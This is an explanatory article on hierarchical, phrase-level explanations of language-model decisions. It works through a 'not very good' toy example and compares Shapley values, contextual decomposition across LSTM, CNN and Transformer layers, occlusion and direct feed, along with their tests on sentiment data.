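# Hierarchical explanations of language models: how words combine into decisions, and whether one account fits every architecture

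## What a hierarchical explanation shows

A hierarchical explanation describes how a trained language model reached a single decision, usually as a tree. The leaves are the words of the input, the higher nodes are groups of words, and the root is the whole input. Each node has a phrase score, a number that measures how much that group of words, taken together, pushes the model towards a given output. Starting from the leaves, a reader can follow how words combine into phrases and phrases into a decision, such as classifying a film review as negative.

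People need such explanations because a neural network's output doesn't come with reasons. The network computes it through layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of constants set by training, and nobody can read a rule for negation off those constants. In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) identified a central gap in understanding how neural models handle negation and combine the meanings of a sentence's parts. Much of the work on this gap uses sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text such as a review is positive or negative, where one "not" can reverse the right answer.

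### One number per word

Most explanations of text models have less structure than a tree. A word attribution scores each input word by how much it pushed the model towards the output, and software can show the scores as a heat map over the text.

The simplest way to score a word's importance is masking, which means replacing the word with a neutral token or a vector of zeros, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. Negation can make these scores misleading. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting", where removing "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so masking assigns the word a negative score.

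A more careful method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In a text model the words are the players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the words in the set $S$ are present. A word's Shapley value is its average marginal effect on that score, over all orders in which the words could be added. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it like this:

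$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of words, $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in the order $\pi$. The formula is appealing because a theorem shows that it is the only one that meets four conditions: the values add up to the score of the full input (taking the empty input as zero), interchangeable words get equal values, a word that never changes anything gets zero, and the values behave linearly when one combines two games. An exact answer needs the model's score on all $2^d$ subsets, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, people average over a random sample of orders.

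Everything here depends on $v$, and $v$ depends on what it means for a word to be absent. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). If "absent" means zero for both inputs, each gets half the credit. If the reference point is (1, 0), the second input gets all of it. Neither answer is wrong. Language has no obvious zero, so researchers improvise. After a good deal of experimenting, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, settled on strings of full stops as the neutral input for one method they tested. The masked text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. In that case, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the measured effect reflects how the model extrapolates to strange input and may have little to do with the word's real role.

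### "Not very good"

We set aside the problem of absence and assume that $v$ is known exactly. The numbers below give a model's positive-sentiment score for every subset of the words in "not very good". The phrase comes from a toy figure in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), but we invented the numbers.

| Words present | Score $v$ |
|---|---|
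| none | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | 0 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, good | −2 |
| not, very, good | −3 |

The model behaves sensibly. "Good" is positive, "very" strengthens it, and "not" has no effect alone but reverses any praise it is combined with. The three words can be added in six different orders, and each row of the next table lists what each word contributes when it is added.

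| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| not, good, very | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| very, not, good | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| very, good, not | −6 | 0 | +3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| good, very, not | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.67 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

So "good" comes out slightly negative, tied with "very", even though "good" alone scores 2 and "very" alone scores 0. The column for "good" shows that it lowers the score by 3, 2 and 3 in the three orders where "not" is already present, and raises it by 3, 2 and 2 in the other three. The average is calculated correctly, but these changes nearly cancel, which hides that the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is already there.

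Masking one word at a time does no better. It assigns −6 to "not", −1 to "very" and −3 to "good". These scores add up to −10, but the whole phrase scores −3.

A better formula for word scores would not help either, because no three fixed numbers, one per word, can reproduce the table by addition. The single-word rows require "not" to be 0 and "good" to be 2, so "not good" would have to score 2, but it scores −2. Any method that gives each word one fixed number must therefore leave out part of the model's behavior.

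A tree has room for the missing part:

```
           not very good  (−3)
            /             \
       not (0)        very good  (+3)
                       /         \
                  very (0)     good (+2)
```

"Good" scores 2, "very good" scores 3, and adding "not" lowers the score to −3. The interaction at each step is the part of a group's effect that its members do not produce separately. For "very good" it is 3 − (0 + 2) = 1. At the root, "not very good", it is −3 − (0 + 3) = −6. The leaf scores and the interactions add up to the model's output.

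A tree still shows only a selection of the possible word groups. This one shows five of the seven non-empty groups and leaves out "not very" and "not good". If "not" and "very" were joined first, their node would show 0, the root would show an interaction of −5, and a reader would not learn that "very" strengthens "good".

The same problem occurs in real models. Murdoch and colleagues looked at the phrase "used to be my favorite" in a Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a weight in the 93rd percentile in a simple linear classifier. Yet the four earlier attribution methods they tried scored it as neutral or highly negative, because each included the effect of the rest of the phrase in the word's score. Their method, contextual decomposition, splits a network's internal values into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder. It scored "my favorite" as strongly positive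 and "used to be" as strongly negative.

A tree can also show where a model made a mistake. Singh and colleagues examined a film review that a model had wrongly classified as positive. The tree correctly showed "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about the cast failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appeared only at the node that joined the two phrases.

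### The models and the test sentences

Four kinds of network recur in this literature. All of them turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector and pass the vectors through layers. The vector a layer computes for a word or sentence is called a hidden state.

- A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each covering a few neighbouring words, and usually keeps only the strongest response of each filter. A filter one word wide can never cover "not" and "good" together; a filter three words wide can.
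- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the words in order and carries a memory along. At every step, gates with values between 0 and 1 multiply the old memory and the new material, and so set how much of each survives. Because the gates depend on earlier words as well as the current one, these multiplications are where words interact.
- BERT is a Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other through a weighted mixture called attention. Developers first train it on a large body of text, largely by having it fill in hidden words, and then adapt it to a task. For classification it uses the hidden state of a special marker at the start of the input.
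- A generative Transformer, the design behind most chat models, draws only on earlier positions and predicts the next token. It has no short list of classes, so whoever wants an explanation must first choose which piece of output to explain.

The two most important datasets are SST-2 and CoLA. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. It is useful here because people scored the phrases in each sentence's grammatical tree as well as the whole sentence. CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, contains English sentences that people marked as grammatically acceptable or not.

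High accuracy on SST-2 is weak evidence that a model composes meaning, because a model can do well by counting positive and negative words. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM got 87.2% of the treebank's two-class test right, and a linear model that ignores word order got 83.2%. CoLA, which tests grammar, is harder to do well on this way. In *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained four models on both tasks. On SST-2, BERT reached 93% and the other three (a CNN, an LSTM and a Transformer without BERT's prior training) scored between 82% and 85%. On CoLA, which they scored by a correlation where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT got 0.61 and the others all scored below 0.16, so those three had little grammatical skill to explain.

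### Faithful and plausible

Readers can easily believe the tree for "not very good" because it matches how a grammarian would bracket the phrase. That agreement doesn't show whether the model works that way.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually computes. An explanation can be either one without the other, and they consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes that explanation for the program's reasoning.

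The running example shows that an explanation can be convincing but false. Suppose a second model gives "not" −6, "very" +1 and "good" +2 wherever they occur, and adds the scores. Like the first model, it scores "very good" at 3 and the whole phrase at −3. The earlier tree would look just as convincing for this model, but it would be false, because the model doesn't negate anything and only gives "not" a large negative score. The two models differ on other inputs. "Not" by itself scores 0 in the first and −6 in the second, and the second would also subtract 6 for the "not" in "not bad". A plain heat map would be perfectly faithful to the second model, because its words contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg observe is what heat maps presuppose.

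People's approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement and human labels as tests of it, partly because an explanation must also be right about a model's mistakes, where the human label is no guide. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the model's answer whenever punctuation was highlighted, even though the highlights would explain nothing about how the model reached it. The same caution applies to the phrase scores in SST-2, which people assigned, so matching them shows that an explanation agrees with people, not that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will be faithful without exception, and they propose asking whether it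 is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

### Explaining a model or building one that explains itself

The explanations described so far are post-hoc, meaning that someone trains a model for accuracy and analyses it afterwards. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, contrast this with inherently explainable models, such as small decision trees, whose workings a person can trace directly. Some researchers try to design neural networks with the same property.

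HINT, a document classifier from Yan, He and Gui (2022), *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, explains its decisions at three levels: important words, a topic and a label for each sentence, and a grouping of the sentences by topic. It computes two vectors for each sentence, one from an LSTM with attention that represents the information relevant to the label, and one that represents the sentence's topic. It then links sentences with similar topics, pools them and classifies the document. For one hostile film review, HINT traced the verdict to general complaints, the actors' performance and an inconsistent plot. The design did not reduce accuracy. On IMDB film reviews, HINT classified 89.1% correctly, compared with 87.6% for BERT, 87.3% for an LSTM and 83.4% for a CNN.

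But HINT's hierarchy starts at the level of whole sentences, where the tree for "not very good" stops. Within a sentence, an ordinary LSTM still combines the words, and the explanation includes only which of them got high attention weights, so it would not show "not" reversing "good". Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same tests as any post-hoc method also applies to HINT. Attention weights had already failed some of those tests.

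Madsen and colleagues have applied the built-in approach to Steerling-8B, a generative model with about eight billion parameters. The model is trained to restore masked tokens, so masking a word to mark it as absent produces a kind of input the model was trained on. This resolves the worry about strange inputs but not the one about negation, because an input token's score is still the change in output when that token alone is removed. In the running example, this rule gives "good" a score of −3.

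### Three meanings of "unified"

Guan and colleagues promised a "deep and unified understanding" of language models. By "deep" they meant that the method examines the intermediate layers as well as the input and output. "Unified" is less clear, because papers in this area use it for claims of very different strength.

An account can fit every architecture in the sense that the same method runs on all of them. Guan and colleagues call this property generality. Masking has it because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

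Fitting every architecture can also mean producing scores that are comparable between models, which Guan and colleagues call coherency. This is harder. If every number in the running example is doubled, the model makes the same decisions, but "good" scores 4 instead of 2. A 4 in one network and a 2 in another may therefore mean the same thing. Guan and colleagues show the same problem between layers of a single network, where a gradient-based method picked out the third layer only because its parameters were large. To fix this, they measure how much information about each word a hidden state retains.

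"Unified" can also mean that the architectures combine words in similar ways, which is an empirical question that the choice of measure can't settle. Guan and colleagues' own paper gives evidence against it. They found that their CNN, LSTM and Transformer had similar accuracy on sentiment but used quite different words and worked quite differently inside. A method can be unified in both of the other senses and still reveal that the models have little in common.

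Practitioners mostly want comparable scores. For *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 38 students and developers, who had tried five models on average in their latest project. Of these, 84% were interested or extremely interested in a tool for examining and comparing models in a unified way. One expert they interviewed wanted to know whether a model judges a long sentence by its phrases or "simply by counting positive and negative words".

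### From 2018 to 2026

This line of work began in 2018, when Murdoch and colleagues introduced phrase scores for LSTMs. Later that year, Singh and colleagues extended the scores to CNNs and arranged them in trees. In 2019, Guan and colleagues introduced their information measure, and Jin and colleagues argued that a phrase's score should not change with the words around it, testing their own scores on LSTMs and BERT. Li and colleagues extended the information measure from words to phrases in 2022. As inputs grew longer, choosing which units to score became harder. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the stretches of text, because scoring word by word is slow on long documents and misses meaning that spans several words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead uses an algorithm to group tokens into spans according to the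 attention between them. Other researchers have studied the network's internal computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's parameters into small components and graphs how information passes between them, layer by layer, on a single prompt. Each link in such a graph still reduces a non-linear interaction to one number.

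## Scoring a phrase by splitting the network's activations

Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues devised for LSTMs, gets phrase scores by following a phrase through the network's arithmetic. The model runs on the whole sentence as usual, but wherever it computes a hidden state $h$, CD keeps two vectors that add up to it:

$$h = \beta + \gamma$$

The vector $\beta$ holds what comes from the chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma$ holds everything else, including what the phrase and the surrounding words produce jointly. The model multiplies its last hidden state by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each class, so $W\beta$ is the phrase score and $W\gamma$ is the contribution of the rest. Scoring a different phrase requires repeating the procedure with a different starting split.

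The hard part is carrying the split from the input to the output. Each kind of layer needs a rule that turns an incoming $\beta$ and $\gamma$ into an outgoing pair, and most layers allow more than one.

### The rules for an LSTM

Multiplying by a matrix keeps the two parts separate, because $W(\beta+\gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. Most layers also add a bias, a constant learned in training that doesn't come from any word. Murdoch and colleagues keep it as a third term for as long as they can.

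The gates are harder. At step $t$, an LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ like this:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new material, $i_t$ is its gate, $f_t$ is the gate for the old memory, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Suppose each gate is already a sum of a phrase part, an outside part and a bias part. Multiplying two such sums gives nine products. The table shows these products for one entry with invented numbers, where the gate is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the new material is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2.

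| | New material: phrase 0.5 | New material: outside −0.9 | New material: bias 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: phrase 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.36 | 0.08 |
| Gate: outside 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Gate: bias 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.02 |

CD puts a product in $\beta$ if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from the bias. These sum to 0.20 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.33. The other six products go into $\gamma$ and sum to −0.49. Together, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to the true value, −0.16.

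CD separates interactions between words from the effects of single words. It puts the product of a "not" factor and a "good" factor into $\gamma$ when the chosen phrase is "good", but into $\beta$ when the phrase is "not good". Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score therefore leaves roughly the effect of their interaction.

It remains to write each gate as a sum in the first place. A gate applies a curved function, the sigmoid, to a sum of terms, and the new material comes from a similar function, tanh. Neither splits neatly, since $\tanh(y_1+y_2)$ isn't $\tanh(y_1)+\tanh(y_2)$. CD therefore gives each term its Shapley value, averaged over the orders in which the terms can be added. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

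$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)]\big)$$

There are at most four terms, so there are at most 24 orders. The formula treats a missing term as zero, which again raises the problem of what "absent" means.

Murdoch and colleagues always add the bias first, because this improved their results. They do not split the output gate, which scales the memory as it becomes the hidden state, because splitting it did not help. That gate depends on all the words read so far, so the context still rescales the phrase's score.

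### Tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on SST and on Yelp reviews, where their LSTM misclassified 4.6% of the test set. They compared it with four other methods:

- Gradient multiplies each word's vector by the rate at which the output changes with it.
- Integrated gradients adds up such rates along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
- Leave one out is masking.
- Cell decomposition, an earlier method from Murdoch and Szlam, splits the LSTM's output into one term per word.

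| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

The word columns compare each method's scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. CD has a small lead on SST and comes second on Yelp, so it does not stand out on single words.

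The last column covers phrases that make up between one and two thirds of a review and have the opposite sentiment to the whole. It measures how far apart a method's scores for the positive and negative phrases are, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Integrated gradients labelled 87% of the positive phrases as negative. The comparison somewhat favours CD, because three of the other methods score only single words, so Murdoch and colleagues had to sum these scores to score a phrase. But leave one out can mask a whole phrase, and it still did worse than CD.

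For the negation test, Murdoch and colleagues searched SST for short phrases that open with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". From CD's score for each phrase, they subtracted its scores for the negation and for the words being negated, which left the interaction between the two. CD's interactions formed two distinct groups, one for negated praise and one for negated criticism, while those from leave-one-out overlapped around zero. A model that merely gave "not" a fixed negative score would leave no interaction, so if CD splits the activations correctly, the LSTM had learned to negate the words that follow.

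The vector $\beta$ is useful even before it is converted to a score. When these vectors were averaged over the dataset, the one for the interaction in "not entertaining" was closest to those for "not funny" and "not engaging", and the one for "not bad" was closest to the one for "never dull".

These tests omitted a simple baseline, which is to give the model the phrase alone and read off its output. When Jin and colleagues tried this on their own SST-2 LSTM, the scores correlated better than CD's with the linear coefficients (0.68 against 0.62) and with people's phrase labels (0.56 against 0.47). The baseline also beat CD on Yelp. CD did better on a task of identifying how two people or organisations in a sentence are related, but for short sentiment phrases, splitting the activations may not be worth the effort.

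### Convolution, pooling and ReLU

CNNs have no gates, but they have layers that LSTMs lack. Singh and colleagues first extended the LSTM rules to CNNs in the obvious way, but the result worked badly on deep image networks, so they changed how they handled the ReLU and the bias.

A ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The generalised rule gives the phrase whatever the ReLU would output for $\beta$ alone, and the remainder gets the difference:

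$$\beta' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

If $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -3$, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Under the original averaging rule, the phrase raises the output from 0 to 2 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its score is the average, 1. The generalised rule gives it a score of 2.

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Output | Averaging rule: phrase, rest | Generalised rule: phrase, rest |
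|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| 2 | +1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| −1 | +3 | 2 | −0.5, 2.5 | 0, 2 |

The rules agree in the middle row, where nothing gets cut off, but disagree when the phrase and its context have opposite effects, as in negation. In the last row, the phrase lowers the unit's output from 3 to 2, yet the generalised rule gives it no share of that effect.

For the bias $b$ of a linear or convolutional layer, Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the size of the two parts:

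$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta|+|W\gamma|}\, b$$

The remainder gets the rest of the bias. If $W\beta = 3$, $W\gamma = -1$ and $b = 2$, the phrase gets three quarters of the bias, for a total of 4.5, and the remainder gets one quarter, for a total of −0.5. A convolution is a small linear layer applied at each position, so the same rule applies.

Max-pooling keeps each filter's strongest response. The rule for this step finds the position of that response on the full input and takes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from there. Suppose a filter's response is 5 at one position, with 1 of that coming from the phrase, and 3 at another, all of it from the phrase. The rule selects the first position and gives the phrase 1, although the phrase alone would have produced 3. The pooling rule therefore depends on the full sentence, whereas the ReLU rule treats the phrase as if it were alone. Either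 principle is defensible, but a CNN's phrase score mixes the two.

Singh and colleagues chose these rules largely by looking at heat maps of images. Dividing the bias made the maps less noisy, and the new ReLU rule stopped scores from growing implausibly large in regions that should not matter. Neither change had much effect on their smaller SST and MNIST (handwritten digit) models. Inspecting heat maps is a reasonable way to debug a method, but it favors explanations that look plausible. A model that really did rely on irrelevant regions would have produced the kind of map they were trying to eliminate.

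### Singular and male by default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied CD to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. Such models usually choose "greet" over "greets" after "The boys near the car", and Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know whether that choice comes from "boys".

The original rule was too strict for this because it removes from $\beta$ every product with an outside factor, and the words between subject and verb help determine when the network uses the subject's number. Jumelet and colleagues therefore kept the products in which the phrase supplies the content and outside words supply the gate. They could also treat the network's biases as the "phrase" and test what the model would predict from those alone. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each part of the split favours the correct verb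 form.

| Subject, intervening noun | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The biases alone nearly always pick the singular verb, and the model relies on this default when the subject is singular. When the subject is plural, its own contribution is enough to get the verb right, and isolating that contribution removes the errors that the intervening noun causes. Frequency doesn't explain the singular default, since the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

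Pronouns showed a similar pattern. In sentences like "The father likes the woman, because he/she", the biases alone always favoured "he". The full model could override them when the nouns' gender was clear, and it preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences with two female nouns. But it preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences with two occupations stereotypically associated with women. Here the default did match the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

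A word-level heat map would have missed these defaults, because they aren't in any word. The exact percentages are less reliable, because they depend heavily on the order in which the bias is added. Jumelet and colleagues discovered this after their paper's review and switched from adding the bias first, as Murdoch and colleagues had done, to averaging over all orders. On the simplest singular sentences, the accuracy of the subject without biases was 7.7% under the old ordering and 69.7% under the new one. The singular default appears either way, but its apparent strength varies with a detail that Murdoch and colleagues covered in one sentence.

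### Attention and layer normalisation

A Transformer's attention layer uses linear steps to compute a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares one position's query with every position's key to get scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for that position is the weighted sum of the values. So a phrase can affect the result both through its values and by changing the weights used at other positions.

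Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, handled only the values. They held the attention weights $\alpha$ fixed and split the rest:

$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\beta^{v}_j, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma^{v}_j$$

Here $\beta^v_j$ and $\gamma^v_j$ are the two parts of the value at position $j$. They found this rule simple and reliable, and used it to pick out words and phrases of contrasting sentiment in SST-2. But if "not" works by redirecting attention, the rule assigns the effect of "not" to the words that receive the attention.

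The final version of that paper, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), uses a different rule that splits the queries and keys as well. The rule multiplies the phrase's part of the query by the phrase's part of the key, applies softmax to the result, and multiplies by the phrase's part of the value. Whatever is left goes into $\gamma$.

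The later rule accounts for the phrase's influence on attention, but it can give the phrase a much larger contribution than fixed weights would, because softmax weights add up to 1 even when all the scores are zero. Suppose a word outside the phrase gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to a one-word phrase whose value is 10. With fixed weights, the phrase contributes 1. Under the later rule, in the first layer, the outside word's query has no phrase part, so the phrase's attention scores are zero everywhere. Softmax turns them into equal weights of 0.5, and the phrase contributes 5. The remainder then has to include −4 to offset the extra 4. Hsu and colleagues tested this rule on the network's internal components, not on phrases, so their results don't show whether it gives sensible phrase scores.

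Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. The mean splits exactly between the two parts, but the standard deviation doesn't because it depends on both together. Hsu and colleagues say that attention is the only module earlier rules didn't cover, and they give no equation for layer normalisation. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), which separates the effects of words from those of their positions, uses the common workaround of dividing both parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector, which makes the split approximate.

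The approximation can give a phrase credit for an output that would be the same without it. Let the phrase's part of a two-number vector be $\beta = (1,-1)$ and the remainder be $\gamma = (3,-3)$. Their sum is $(4,-4)$, with standard deviation 4, so normalisation outputs $(1,-1)$ and the approximation assigns a quarter of that to the phrase. Without the phrase, the vector would be $(3,-3)$, with standard deviation 3, and normalisation would still output $(1,-1)$.

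Other methods take similar shortcuts. Jin and colleagues' variant of CD leaves softmax unsplit. For short phrases it also leaves the divisor unsplit, on the assumption that a few words barely change it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two related techniques that treat both the attention weights and the divisor as constants, which it calls simplifying assumptions. A third technique in the paper does pass credit to the attention weights, by dividing the credit for each product equally between its two factors.

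### From phrases to attention heads

$\beta$ does not have to start as a phrase. Hsu and colleagues start with an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. They set $\gamma$ to the head's average output over comparison inputs and $\beta$ to its deviation from that average on the current input, then carry the split forward through the network. They repeat this for many heads, working backwards from the output, to find a circuit, which is a small set of heads that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task.

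In one of their tasks, GPT-2 small, an early generative model, had to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Across three such tasks, their scores agreed closely with circuits that other researchers had found by hand (97% on a scale where chance is 50%). The search took seconds, whereas an established automatic method often took hours. But the circuits found by hand reproduced the model's behaviour better than their circuits of the same size.

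Carrying a split through many layers can also make the values unstable, with a large positive $\beta$ and a large negative $\gamma$ nearly cancelling. When the two parts have opposite signs at some entry, Hsu and colleagues set one to zero and put the whole sum in the other. This keeps the values stable, but it also removes evidence that a phrase and its context have opposing effects, which a hierarchical explanation is supposed to show.

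Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, applied the method to ordinary text instead of template sentences, scoring sentiment with two Llama models of about one and three billion parameters. Ordinary sentences have no obvious comparison inputs, so the team averaged over examples drawn equally from each class. They also replaced Hsu and colleagues' measure of a head's importance, which ignores direction, with one that is positive only if the head supports the correct label.

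Then they checked the scores by intervening on the model. In the smaller model, CD selected about 63 of 512 heads. Replacing the outputs of those heads with their averages cut accuracy on Indonesian text by 53%, while doing the same to equally many random heads from outside the circuit cut it by 14%. In the larger model the figures were 54% and 4%, but replacing the lowest-scoring heads also cut accuracy by 31%, so those heads mattered too. This is better evidence than a sensible-looking heat map, because the test doesn't depend on CD's rules. It supports using CD to find important heads but provides little evidence about its phrase scores.

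### How much depends on the rules

Singh and colleagues report that scoring one phrase with CD takes about as much compute as one forward pass (one ordinary run of the model). Hsu and colleagues report a similar figure for Transformers, with less than three times the memory. A sentence of 20 words has 210 unbroken phrases, so scoring all of them takes about 210 runs. Exact Shapley values for the same 20 words would take more than a million runs.

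It is also exact in the sense that the phrase score and the remainder always add up to the model's output. Any rule has this property if one computes $\gamma$ by subtraction, so checking the sum can reveal a programming error but not a bad rule.

On Jin and colleagues' SST-2 LSTM, word scores from the original rules correlated at 0.62 with a linear model's coefficients, but the correlation was only 0.25 with the generalised rules. This may be partly because Jin and colleagues applied the ReLU rule to every activation function. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so a phrase that contributes nothing to a gate would still get credit for half-opening it. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) gives that rule only for ReLU and refers readers to the averaging rule for sigmoid and tanh.

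On BERT, both sets of rules did poorly, with word correlations of 0.23 and 0.31, while a gradient-based method reached 0.51. Agreement with a linear model is a crude test, particularly for BERT, since there is less reason to expect it to behave like one. Still, CD's good results on LSTMs don't automatically carry over to Transformers. Each new kind of layer needs its own rules and tests, so a difference between two architectures' scores may come from the rules rather than the models. More fundamentally, Jin and colleagues object that $\beta$ still depends on the words around the phrase, because both the averaging rule and the division of the bias use $\gamma$.

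## Scoring a phrase by removing it and varying its context

Occlusion needs none of contextual decomposition's layer rules. It is masking applied to a whole phrase, usually with padding tokens, and the fall in the output is the phrase's score:

$$\phi(p) = s(x) - s(x \setminus p)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the input $x$, and $x \setminus p$ is the same input with the phrase $p$ masked. For two-class sentiment, $s$ is the positive class's score minus the negative class's.

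Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. Two examples are "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is high praise, and "enjoying" in the complaint "i should be enjoying this". In both phrases, the surrounding words reverse the word's usual sentiment.

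The same thing happens in the running example, where masking gave "not" −6 and, because "not" was present, gave "good" −3. "Very good" also gets −3. A tree of these scores would be badly misleading, because the interaction at the root would be −3 − (−6 − 3) = +6, as if joining "not" to "very good" made the phrase more positive. Scoring each phrase alone gave an interaction of −6.

That reversal isn't a quirk of the invented numbers. If two phrases $a$ and $b$ make up the whole input, and the empty input scores zero, the interaction computed from occlusion scores is

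$$v(ab) - [v(ab)-v(b)] - [v(ab)-v(a)] = -\,[v(ab)-v(a)-v(b)]$$

which is always the true interaction with its sign flipped. Each occlusion score already includes the effect of combining the two phrases, so the subtraction removes that effect twice.

### Two requirements

Jin and colleagues propose that the scores in a tree should have two properties. The first is non-additivity, which means a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. Occlusion has this property, but summing the Shapley values of single words does not. The second is context independence, which occlusion lacks.

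They derive the second property from the definition of an interaction in cooperative game theory. Given some words $S$ that are already present, the interaction between phrases $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$I_S = [v(S \cup p_1 \cup p_2) - v(S)] - [v(S\cup p_1) - v(S)] - [v(S\cup p_2)-v(S)]$$

The last two brackets are the separate contributions of the two phrases, each computed without the other. Subtracting two phrase scores from a joint score therefore gives an interaction only if neither phrase's score depends on the other phrase. For a tree that starts from single words, Jin and colleagues go further and take $S$ to be empty, so a phrase's score does not depend on any word outside it.

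Their proof that CD violates this uses the dependence of $\beta$ on $\gamma$ described earlier. For example, if a phrase contributes $\beta = 1$ to a tanh unit, CD's averaging rule gives the phrase 0.76 when $\gamma = 0$ and 0.40 when $\gamma = 2$. The successor method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), has the same problem when it divides a bias. In the earlier example, a phrase that contributed 3 had 4.5 after receiving its share of the bias. It would have 4 if the context contributed −3 instead of −1.

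The proof shows that CD scores can change with the context, but finding out how much they change in a trained network requires an experiment.

### Feeding the phrase alone

Giving the model the phrase alone, which Jin and colleagues call direct feed, satisfies both requirements. This is the simple baseline that beat CD on the sentiment LSTM. In the running example, it produces exactly the scores in the original tree.

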